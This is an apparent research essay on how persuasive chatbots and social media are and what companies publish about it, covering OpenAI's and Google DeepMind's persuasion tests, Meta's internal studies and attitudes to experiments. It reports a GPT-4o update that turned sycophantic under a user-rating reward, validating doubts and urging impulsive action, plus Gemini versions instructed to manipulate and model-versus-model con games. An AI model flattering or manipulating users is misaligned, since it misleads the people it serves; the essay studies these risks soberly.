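Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by asking for people's opinions before the experiment. If the earlier answers have a correlation of *r* with the later ones, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for a stable political opinion, they need 36% as many people.

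| Effect in standard deviations | Source of the effect | People per group | People per group if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One open conversation (Kalla) | 121 | 44 |
| 0.10 | Following creators for five months (Chmel and colleagues) | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion (Kalla) | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.02 | Facebook's emotion study | 39,300 | 14,100 |

If the stealth experiment's three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. That was enough to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.07 if people's earlier answers predicted their later ones well. The experiment could therefore show that hidden persuasion was much weaker than an open conversation, but it was too small to distinguish an effect of 0.034 from no effect unless earlier answers predicted later ones almost perfectly.

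The cost depends on how long each person takes part. At £12 an hour, roughly what the British researchers paid, a 20-minute session costs £4 per person. Two groups large enough to detect an effect of 0.36 would cost less than £1,000 in total, while detecting an effect of 0.034 would cost about £109,000. Long field experiments cost far more. Paying participants $20 for each of nine quizzes comes to as much as $180 per person, or up to about $2.4 million for a treated group of 13,600.

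A chatbot company with 100 million users could run the same test on 0.03% of them without paying anyone. Some questions need even larger samples. For example, detecting a difference of 0.034 between the effect on men and the effect on women takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size.

Platforms therefore have an advantage in large studies, whatever the ethics rules are. A professor who no longer needed ethics approval would still have to find 27,200 people and persuade them to use a chatbot for weeks. Requiring consent makes recruiting harder because some people refuse, but a waiver wouldn't give the professor access to a company's users. Still, 76,977 adults consented to short conversations in the 2025 British experiments. With enough public money, outsiders can detect quite small effects, as long as they don't need to follow people for months.

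### Do laboratory effects carry into ordinary life?

In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to have a conversation they might otherwise never have had. Drawing on political science, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a message must reach people and hold their attention before they can accept or reject it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, so the paper compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning by the cost of persuading a voter, including the cost of reaching them.

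Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects, but they write that it is unclear how many people would keep up a long, demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also argues that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use a superhuman persuader, we should be able to see it working. He finds no evidence that it is, and concludes that success in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion. The lack of visible cases is some evidence for this, but weaker than he suggests, because campaigns and intelligence agencies have little reason to announce that they changed people's minds this way, and outsiders can't read people's conversations with commercial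 chatbots.

The eight-week experiment, published about a week after Tadepalli's essay, is stronger evidence because it measured persuasion in conditions closer to normal use. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a good reason not to treat a 12-point effect in a survey as a forecast of how chatbots will affect an election.

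But users can start such conversations themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot which party has the better economic policy has already given it their attention, as a participant in a survey experiment does. The stealth chatbot also argued only when one particular policy came up. If that seldom happened, the effect may have been small because people heard few arguments, rather than because hidden arguments don't work. A company or government that wanted to influence users could have its chatbot raise the subject, or argue about many subjects at once.

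The timing may also exaggerate the contrast between hidden and open persuasion. If the researchers recorded opinions soon after the open conversation, they measured its effect near its peak. In the British follow-up, only about a seventh of the AI's original effect remained several months later.

The study of social media creators suggests that influence outside the laboratory can be larger when people are exposed to enough of it. It found an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, roughly three times that of the stealth chatbot, but its participants had watched dozens of videos and had money at stake. Neither experiment shows how much political persuasion people encounter when nobody is paying them.

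To find that out for chatbots, researchers would need to know how often users discuss politics, who raises the subject and which way the answers lean. AI companies have this information in their conversation logs. Ethics rules would be a small obstacle if a company could remove everything that identified its users, though that would be difficult with millions of private conversations. But the company would first have to agree to share the logs.

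## What AI companies publish about persuasion

AI companies publish some of their own research on persuasion, mainly in two kinds of document. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what risks it found. In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. Companies began publishing both voluntarily, and they differ widely on whether to cover persuasion in them.

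### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI has used posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum in the Zurich experiment, without posting anything there. OpenAI (2025) described the method in the January system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

1. OpenAI collected existing posts in which people explained an opinion, such as that guests should take off their shoes by default.
2. It collected persuasive replies that people had written to those posts.
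3. It prompted its models to write replies of their own.
4. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 of these grades and compared the two kinds of reply.

OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, which it defines as the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. o3-mini, GPT-4o and the larger reasoning model o1 scored roughly 80% to 90%. If both sets of grades followed bell curves with the same spread, the average AI reply would be about 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations above the average human one. Many replies get the same grade on a five-point scale, so the exact percentile depends on how OpenAI counted ties.

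An evaluator can grade an argument as persuasive without changing their mind, and the person who wrote the post never saw the AI's reply. So we can't compare this percentile with the deltas the Zurich accounts earned, or with the opinion shifts in survey experiments.

OpenAI did not report who the evaluators in the test were, whether it paid them or whether an ethics board had reviewed the work. A university team would have had to ask its board, but approval would probably have been quick, because grading written arguments is about as low-risk as research on people gets. Ethics rules therefore can't explain why a company ran this test and a university didn't.

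In a second test, people read two short political messages by different models, as if on social media, and chose the more persuasive one. They chose o1's messages over GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did better than o3-mini. The test ranks the models but doesn't measure whether any of them changes opinions.

Two further tests involved no people. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model that has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without the usual safety training got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the available money, averaging about $11 per payment. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to make another say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion, and the same version of o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time. These games are cheap and easy to repeat, but a language model playing the victim may be much more or much less gullible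 than a person. OpenAI also acknowledged that weeks or months of contact with a model might have effects that its tests on people missed.

At the time, OpenAI rated each model's persuasion risk as low, medium, high or critical, and its rules forbade releasing a model that was still above medium after safety measures. It rated o3-mini medium because the model's arguments were about as persuasive as people's but no better than those of top human writers. OpenAI chose the ChangeMyView test, judged the result itself, and set the standard for "clear superhuman performance" on it, which was a score well above the 95th percentile.

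### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Less than three months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as revised on April 15, it tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
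- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The outcome would be new, in that nobody could achieve it with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

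The change also removed a commitment to publish. In the framework, OpenAI promises to release test results for every tracked category when it launches a major model. For "research categories," which it considers important but not ready for tracking, it promises to share summaries where feasible. Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI wrote that it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but its statement on persuasion includes no similar promise about the findings.

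*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He said it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service because it is hard to test before release and much vaguer than a risk such as helping someone carry out a chemical attack.

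The defense is partly right. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions, but they have no accepted way to estimate severe harm from a shift of a few points on a survey. This is a good reason to interpret the tests cautiously but a weak reason to stop reporting them. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also narrow. It covers deaths, injuries and financial losses, so an election decided by mass manipulation might not qualify unless violence or economic collapse followed.

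The public lost a regular source of findings on AI persuasion because a company changed which risks it considered serious enough to track. Ethics rules had no evident part in that decision.

OpenAI has since put manipulation back into a published policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three levels of capability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory." It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

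Monitoring can catch things that no study of volunteers would, such as a network of accounts using ChatGPT to write propaganda. It is less useful for measuring how much ordinary users change their minds. The evidence also stays with OpenAI, whereas outsiders can repeat a test on volunteers.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision, when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Harmful manipulation means influence that deceives people, or exploits their emotional or cognitive weaknesses, to their detriment. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety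 Framework*). The wording contains no number, so outsiders can't tell from an experiment's results whether a model has reached the threshold.

The company's main evidence is an unusually large study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It describes nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

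As in other survey experiments, participants gave their opinion before and after the conversation or reading. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first talked with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. The second talked with a version that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers gave it no instructions to manipulate and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The third had no chatbot and read cards that favored one side.

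Afterwards, participants also made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the US, to a civic organization. In finance, they could invest a bonus, and in health, they could trade one for a trial of a dietary supplement. The organizations, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers revealed in a debriefing with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

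The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In finance, both versions were more likely than the cards to reverse people's opinions and to get them to invest their bonus. In health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing opinions. The health cards may have been more persuasive than the finance cards, since they quoted invented reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards summarized the views of analysts. Results in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

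In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to manipulate people, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. Yet on most measures the researchers found no significant difference in how many people the two versions persuaded. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, but this doesn't show that they backfire, because Gemini may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

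The comparison with cards is the design's main weakness. A conversation is more engaging than a set of cards and lets people ask questions, so it might change more minds without any manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success may include the effects of honest persuasion.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google was releasing all the materials needed to run the same experiments. Akbulut and colleagues wrote that they also "aim to" release their data. With the materials alone, other researchers can repeat the study but can't check the original analysis. King described the toolkit as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world," but warned in the same paragraph that behavior in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict what happens outside it.

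Google DeepMind's internal ethics board, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, supervised the study. According to Akbulut and colleagues, independent academics chair the board. That is more outside involvement than Facebook's internal review had, but the protection it gives depends on who else sits on the board and whether the board can refuse a study.

The researchers worked under ethical limits much like those at a university. They cited the Belmont Report and wrote that they could not defend causing real harm to participants, which is one reason the stakes were so low. King says the company is still working out how to ethically study manipulation that involves people's deeply held beliefs. Company researchers who follow such standards face the same trade-off between realism and safety as academics.

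A well-funded university could have run nearly the same experiments, because they relied on recruited participants and on prompts to a model that outsiders can pay to use. Google's advantages were its budget and the chance to test a model before release. Google also published the results in detail, so this study counts against the displacement claim's fourth premise, that companies publish less than universities would.

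### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published an experiment, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, in April 2024. People rated their agreement with a claim, read one short argument for it and rated their agreement again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, were about as persuasive as those written by people. Anthropic released the arguments and ratings, which let outsiders check the analysis. But the company left persuasion out of its commitments in the October 2024 version of its safety policy because it did not think the capability was well enough understood.

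Meta's safety framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. OpenAI says that framework helped shape its own five criteria. Meta has contributed to public knowledge in another way, by releasing its Llama models, which the British researchers could not otherwise have trained to persuade.

In its 2025 model card for Grok 4, xAI reported a score on MakeMeSay. The score measures persuasion only in a narrow sense, because the target in the game is another AI.

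### The newest system cards

In late 2026, persuasion was still not one of OpenAI's tracked categories. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories, the same three that the company kept in April 2025. Persuasion is also not among the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

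OpenAI does report on some related risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of emotional reliance, meaning a user's dependence on a chatbot for emotional support. Under the company's rules, the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. In tests of how it treats users under 18, Astra followed the rules on emotional reliance better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

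OpenAI bases these tests on some of its most challenging examples from real use, and warns that the scores do not show how often problems occur in ordinary conversations. The tests check the model's replies against the company's rules. Someone would have to follow users over time to find out whether they become less dependent.

### The GPT-4o update

These safety studies are very different from the tests companies use to develop their products. OpenAI described one of those product tests in unusual detail after the test missed a serious problem. On April 25, 2025, ten days after the revision that dropped persuasion, the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled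 their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI had checked the model before release with automated evaluations, expert testers and an A/B test on a small number of users. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer and how they use the product. The automated results looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. It released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

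The training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so an A/B test that measures what users like will tend to favor a flattering model, no matter how many people take part.

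The ChangeMyView test probably wouldn't have caught the problem either, because it measures how well a model argues against an opinion, while a sycophantic model reinforces the opinions people already have. Google DeepMind's design comes closer to measuring this, since one of its measures is whether people become more convinced of what they already believed.

In its account, OpenAI gave no figures for the size of the A/B test or for users' ratings, and did not report how the flattery affected anyone's beliefs. It described several internal checks, but did not mention review by an ethics board. If a university lab had wanted to make its own chatbot more agreeable to users, its ethics board could have asked what would happen to someone in a mental health crisis or someone about to make a reckless decision. That might have drawn attention to the risk earlier, although a board that saw only a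 routine plan to improve the model's personality could have missed it too.

There is no sign that ethics rules prevented academics from doing this research. OpenAI ran the test because it was about to release an update, and it would have had the same reason if universities had no ethics boards.

### How the disclosures compare

| Disclosure | Participants | Ethics review | Method released | Result released | Live users tested? |
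|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChangeMyView test of o3-mini | Human evaluators, who gave 3,000 grades | None reported | Outline of the steps | Percentile range and risk rating | No |
| OpenAI: MakeMePay | None (two AI models) | Not needed | Yes, as open-source software | Payment rate and share of money obtained | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues: Gemini 3 Pro | 10,101 recruited people | Internal board with independent academic chairs | Full study materials | Detailed results, with data release planned | No |
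| OpenAI: A/B test of the GPT-4o update | A small number of ChatGPT users | None reported | General description, after the update failed | Users seemed to like it, but no figures | Yes |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance tests of GPT-6 Astra | None (examples derived from real use) | None reported | General description | Scores compared with the previous model | No |

OpenAI published the fewest results from the test on live users, and it described that test only after people publicly complained about the model. Fear of bad publicity is at most part of the reason, because companies rarely publish routine A/B tests even when the results are harmless. If OpenAI had noticed the flattery in time and canceled the update, it would have had little reason to tell anyone about the test.

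## What courts, leaks and partnerships have revealed

Lawsuits and a whistleblower have exposed experiments that Meta never published, and academics in one large partnership published results that Meta had given up the right to block. Most of this material concerns users' wellbeing or ordinary political messages, not AI persuasion. But it can help test whether companies publish less than universities would, because it includes the kind of findings that voluntary reports, such as AI developers' system cards, can leave out.

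### Project Mercury

In 2019 Meta began Project Mercury to study how its apps affected polarization, news consumption, wellbeing and daily social life, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). According to Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study*, Meta's scientists then asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week as part of an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. Those who stopped using it "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison."

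The public learned about the experiment in November 2025 from a court filing. US school districts were suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap over harm to students, and the companies had asked the judge to rule in their favor without a trial. The districts' response, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), drew on documents Meta had been forced to hand over.

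The districts allege that Meta called off further work and did not publish the findings. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the company said internally that the "existing media narrative" about it had tainted the results. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison." The districts also accuse Meta of later telling Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Neither news report describes the participants as teenagers, so even a sound result might not have answered that question.

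In the most quoted line in the filing, an employee compares Meta to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. In Legal Reader's fuller version, the employee asks how it would look if the study's results were bad, Meta didn't publish them and someone then leaked them. The wording suggests the employee wrote this before the results were known. If so, it is evidence that staff thought Meta might withhold a bad result, but not an admission that it had.

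Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the experiment was a pilot for a larger study. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after quitting simply because they expect to. Stone said Meta had designed the study to overcome this effect and stopped after the pilot because the design didn't work.

This is a real problem, because people always know whether they have stopped using Facebook, whereas patients in a drug trial can be given a dummy pill without knowing it. The remark about the "existing media narrative" could be a version of the same argument, since people who had read bad news about Facebook would expect to benefit from leaving it. The districts treat the remark as an excuse. The documents were still not public when the news broke, so outsiders could not use them to settle the matter. Meta had asked the court to strike them, although Stone said the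 company objected only to how much the districts wanted to unseal.

A flawed method is a better reason to avoid treating the result as proof than to keep it private. Stone himself said the result confirmed the findings of public deactivation studies. Academics who run those studies would have learned from a report on how Meta tried to remove expectation effects and why the attempt failed.

Academics could do this research without Meta, though. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and in 2020 they reported a small improvement in wellbeing. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (2025) described pilot experiments with 894 people in three countries and plans for a global one. Ethics rules evidently allow this kind of research, so they can't explain why Mercury's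 results stayed inside Meta.

### What the 2026 trials added

No jury in the federal school-district cases has yet decided what Mercury shows. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first case in May 2026, and the next, brought by the Tucson school district, is due for trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies.

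Other trials have produced more testimony about why Meta keeps research private. Tennessee's attorney general told a jury that employees had seen harms to teenagers in the company's own research but that the public "warning never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). A senior Meta data analyst told the same state's jury that the company should not release its user research, because he had seen during a famous leak how it could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). His testimony is unusually direct evidence that fear of bad publicity discourages publication. He is only one employee, and his company was defending itself in court, but he had little to gain from inventing that reason.

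In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed features negligently and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million, and both companies appealed. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September, a New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives willfully deceptive, including nine about the company's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That verdict is a reason to be careful with Meta's descriptions of its own conduct, but it does not establish how many experiments Meta ran or what they found.

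Settlements can stop such information from coming out. The trial in a lawsuit by four states began in Oakland, California, on August 18 and should have lasted through October, but Meta settled with 52 attorneys general after eight days. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor would have access to raw data and internal communications. But the auditor's job is to check that Meta carries out the agreement, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

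Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, said in an early reaction that the settlement had "no real disclosure of harm" (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). The settlement also provides for a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, so it may still produce some public research. How much the foundation can learn will depend on its access to Meta's data.

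### Project Daisy

Another internal experiment became public through a leak. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress and news organizations thousands of pages of internal documents. A Harvard Kennedy School discussion paper, *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, uses them to reconstruct Project Daisy, in which Instagram and Facebook tested hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. The companies aimed to reduce teenagers' anxiety about likes and to improve their own reputation.

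On Instagram, the test version reduced revenue by 1.0% (margin of error 0.9 points) and clicks on advertisements by 0.9%. Users cared less about likes, and some reported "positive impacts on themselves, and on others," but users also found it harder to spot popular posts. Facebook tested the change only in Australia. Revenue there fell by an estimated 0.23% (margin of error 2.29 points), which is too imprecise to show whether the change caused a loss or a gain. Teenagers on Facebook responded much like those on Instagram, but older users had worried little about likes before the test.

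Daisy's effect on wellbeing is less clear than the discussion paper's summary suggests. People can say that a feature had a positive impact without becoming less anxious or depressed. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on the leaked documents, quoted a 2020 slide in which employees wrote that overall measures of wellbeing had not changed.

Meta's researchers leaned toward launching Daisy on Instagram, citing enthusiasm among policymakers, journalists and academics, but called the decision "a judgment call." They recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook, where teenagers were only about 5% of users. Instagram planned to launch it in March 2020. A later document discussed blocking the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, but users had to turn it on.

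The discussion paper concludes that Meta put commercial interests first. That is plausible given the delay and the revenue targets, but the tests also gave Instagram a genuine reason to offer a choice, since some people missed the numbers. The company described this mixed feedback in its public announcement, but the public learned how much revenue the change cost only from the leak.

An outside team could have studied part of this question. A browser extension can hide like counts from a volunteer, but it can't hide the volunteer's own counts from everyone else, as Daisy did. Outsiders also can't see the effect on revenue. Control of the platform explains Meta's advantage better than ethics rules do. The 2026 settlement would make a version of Daisy compulsory for teenagers. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*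 (2026) describes a ban on showing like counts to users under 18, while the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) describes the measure as disabling like counts on teenagers' own posts.

### The 2020 election partnership

Meta has also let academics study its users under an agreement made in advance. For the 2020 US election, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of academics who designed experiments with Meta's researchers. Participants gave consent, and an ethics board at the research organization NORC approved the project. The researchers registered their plans before analyzing the results. Meta funded the research but did not pay the academics. They had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

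In one experiment with more than 20,000 Facebook users, researchers randomly assigned some to see posts in chronological order, while the rest kept the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. Over three months, the chronological group spent less time on the site and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Ethics review therefore did not prevent a large experiment on political influence once Meta had granted access.

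Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was an independent observer of the project. He wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission" and not a model for future collaborations. Meta's employees handled the raw data and knew what the company had collected, so the academics relied on them to learn which questions they could ask, which made the academics' freedom to publish less valuable.

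Meta also controlled the platform being studied. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that the company had temporarily changed its algorithm during the experiment to reduce misinformation around the election. The feed used as the comparison therefore differed somewhat from Facebook's usual one. The finding may still hold for those months, but it may not apply to Facebook's algorithm at other times.

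The partnership also included an experiment much like Mercury. Facebook users deactivated their accounts for either the six weeks before the election or just the first of those weeks. In 2025, academics and Meta employees reported that the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations more than the shorter one. Both groups quit for a time, which may reduce expectation effects but doesn't remove them, since people knew how long they had stayed away.

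In the same year, Meta ran two deactivation experiments whose results were somewhat unfavorable to Facebook. It published one but not the other, Mercury. Meta had promised, before the results were known, not to block the published study, and it made no such promise for Mercury. But the published study was also much larger and longer, and Meta might have released it without the promise.

### Campaigns' private experiments

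Political campaigns also have private knowledge about persuasion. Many test their advertisements in survey experiments before buying airtime. They rarely publish the results, which could help their opponents.

Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues obtained a complete archive of such tests from Swayable, a company that runs them. They reported in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024 that it held 146 experiments by 51 campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents, over six times as many people as took part in the largest British study of AI persuasion. Because the archive included every test on the platform, the researchers did not have to worry that campaigns had released only the flattering ones.

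Some advertisements persuaded people more than others, but common theories about what makes a message work did little to predict which. Campaigns therefore benefit from testing, and those that can afford to show the most persuasive advertisement widely benefit the most. The tests used survey respondents, whom academics can also recruit, so money and a practical need for the answer explain the size of the archive better than ethics rules do. The archive also shows that scientists can obtain private results years later without a leak or a lawsuit, if whoever holds them agrees.

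CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterms. A chatbot loaded with campaign-approved material can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI," and called the decision probably the most complicated of his campaign.

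CBS News describes campaigns trying a new tool, not necessarily running controlled experiments. But a campaign could easily assign voters to different scripts at random and compare their replies. Unlike Swayable's respondents, these voters would not have signed up for a study. A campaign spending its own money would not need an ethics board's approval under the Common Rule, and would have little reason to share its results before the next election.

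### Do companies publish less?

After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* points to a website that catalogues 31 internal Meta studies known through leaks or litigation. After Babel is a newsletter whose writers argue that social media harms teenagers. The catalogue is good evidence that Meta chose not to publish some of its research on users, but it cannot show what share of Meta's research was unfavorable. Lawyers search a company's files for documents that help their case. If a company had run 1,000 studies and 50 looked bad, the public record after a lawsuit might consist almost entirely of those 50.

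Academics leave results unpublished too. In 2014, Annie Franco and two colleagues traced 221 social science experiments run through one publicly funded survey program and found that researchers had never written up nearly two-thirds of those with null results. But academics usually drop such studies because they expect journals to have little interest, and nobody stops them from publishing later. A company employee who wants to publish may need permission from people with a financial interest in the results.

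The premise that companies publish less is well supported for Meta when a finding threatens its reputation. It is harder to say how much science lost. Academics could run their own deactivation studies, but only Meta could have reported what Daisy did to its revenue. These cases also do not establish that AI companies are hiding similar results on persuasion. Meta's research became public after a whistleblower copied thousands of pages and years of litigation forced the company to hand over more. No comparable body of internal persuasion research from an AI developer has come out.

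## Surveys of public attitudes and counts of industry ties

If people think worse of a company for admitting that it ran an experiment, the company has a reason to keep quiet, whether or not any ethics rule applies. Court cases and leaks offer scattered examples of this, mostly from Meta. Psychologists and economists have studied the question more systematically by describing experiments to thousands of people and asking whether they approve. Other researchers have counted scientific papers with ties to technology companies, which helps show who does the research but not why.

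### Do people object to experiments or to what they test?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 people, that tested how common the "A/B illusion" is. In the first, 413 participants read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that he hangs them on a poster in every treatment room. The rest read that he runs an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

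On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The experiment's rating was 0.94 standard deviations below the badge's. The team found smaller effects when it repeated the study. In six other areas, including genetic testing and retirement plans, the effect averaged 0.44 standard deviations. The team found no clear effect for basic income. Healthcare workers disliked the experiments about as much as the public did.

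The descriptions left out whether anyone would ask for consent. In the four studies where the team sorted participants' comments, 18% of those judging an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging a policy. A company doesn't usually ask for consent when it changes its chatbot for everyone, but these results suggest that people will complain about this mainly when the company calls the change a test.

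Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020), based on six studies of corporate experiments. When participants accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. They objected to experiments that included a policy they rejected, but less strongly than they objected to the policy itself.

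The same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, argued in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that Meyer and colleagues had made the wrong comparison. They give the example of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30%, but assigning desserts at random is a problem for 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments.

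The published figures for seven of the scenarios fit this explanation quite well:

| Scenario | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | Sum | Objected to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
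| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

If few people objected to both policies, objections to the policies could account for all or nearly all of the objections to the experiment in every scenario. The data can't show how many people objected to both, because each participant judged only one option. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap from a new sample of 99 people. They calculated that the average person would rate the worse policy at 3.44, about the same as the experiment's 3.48.

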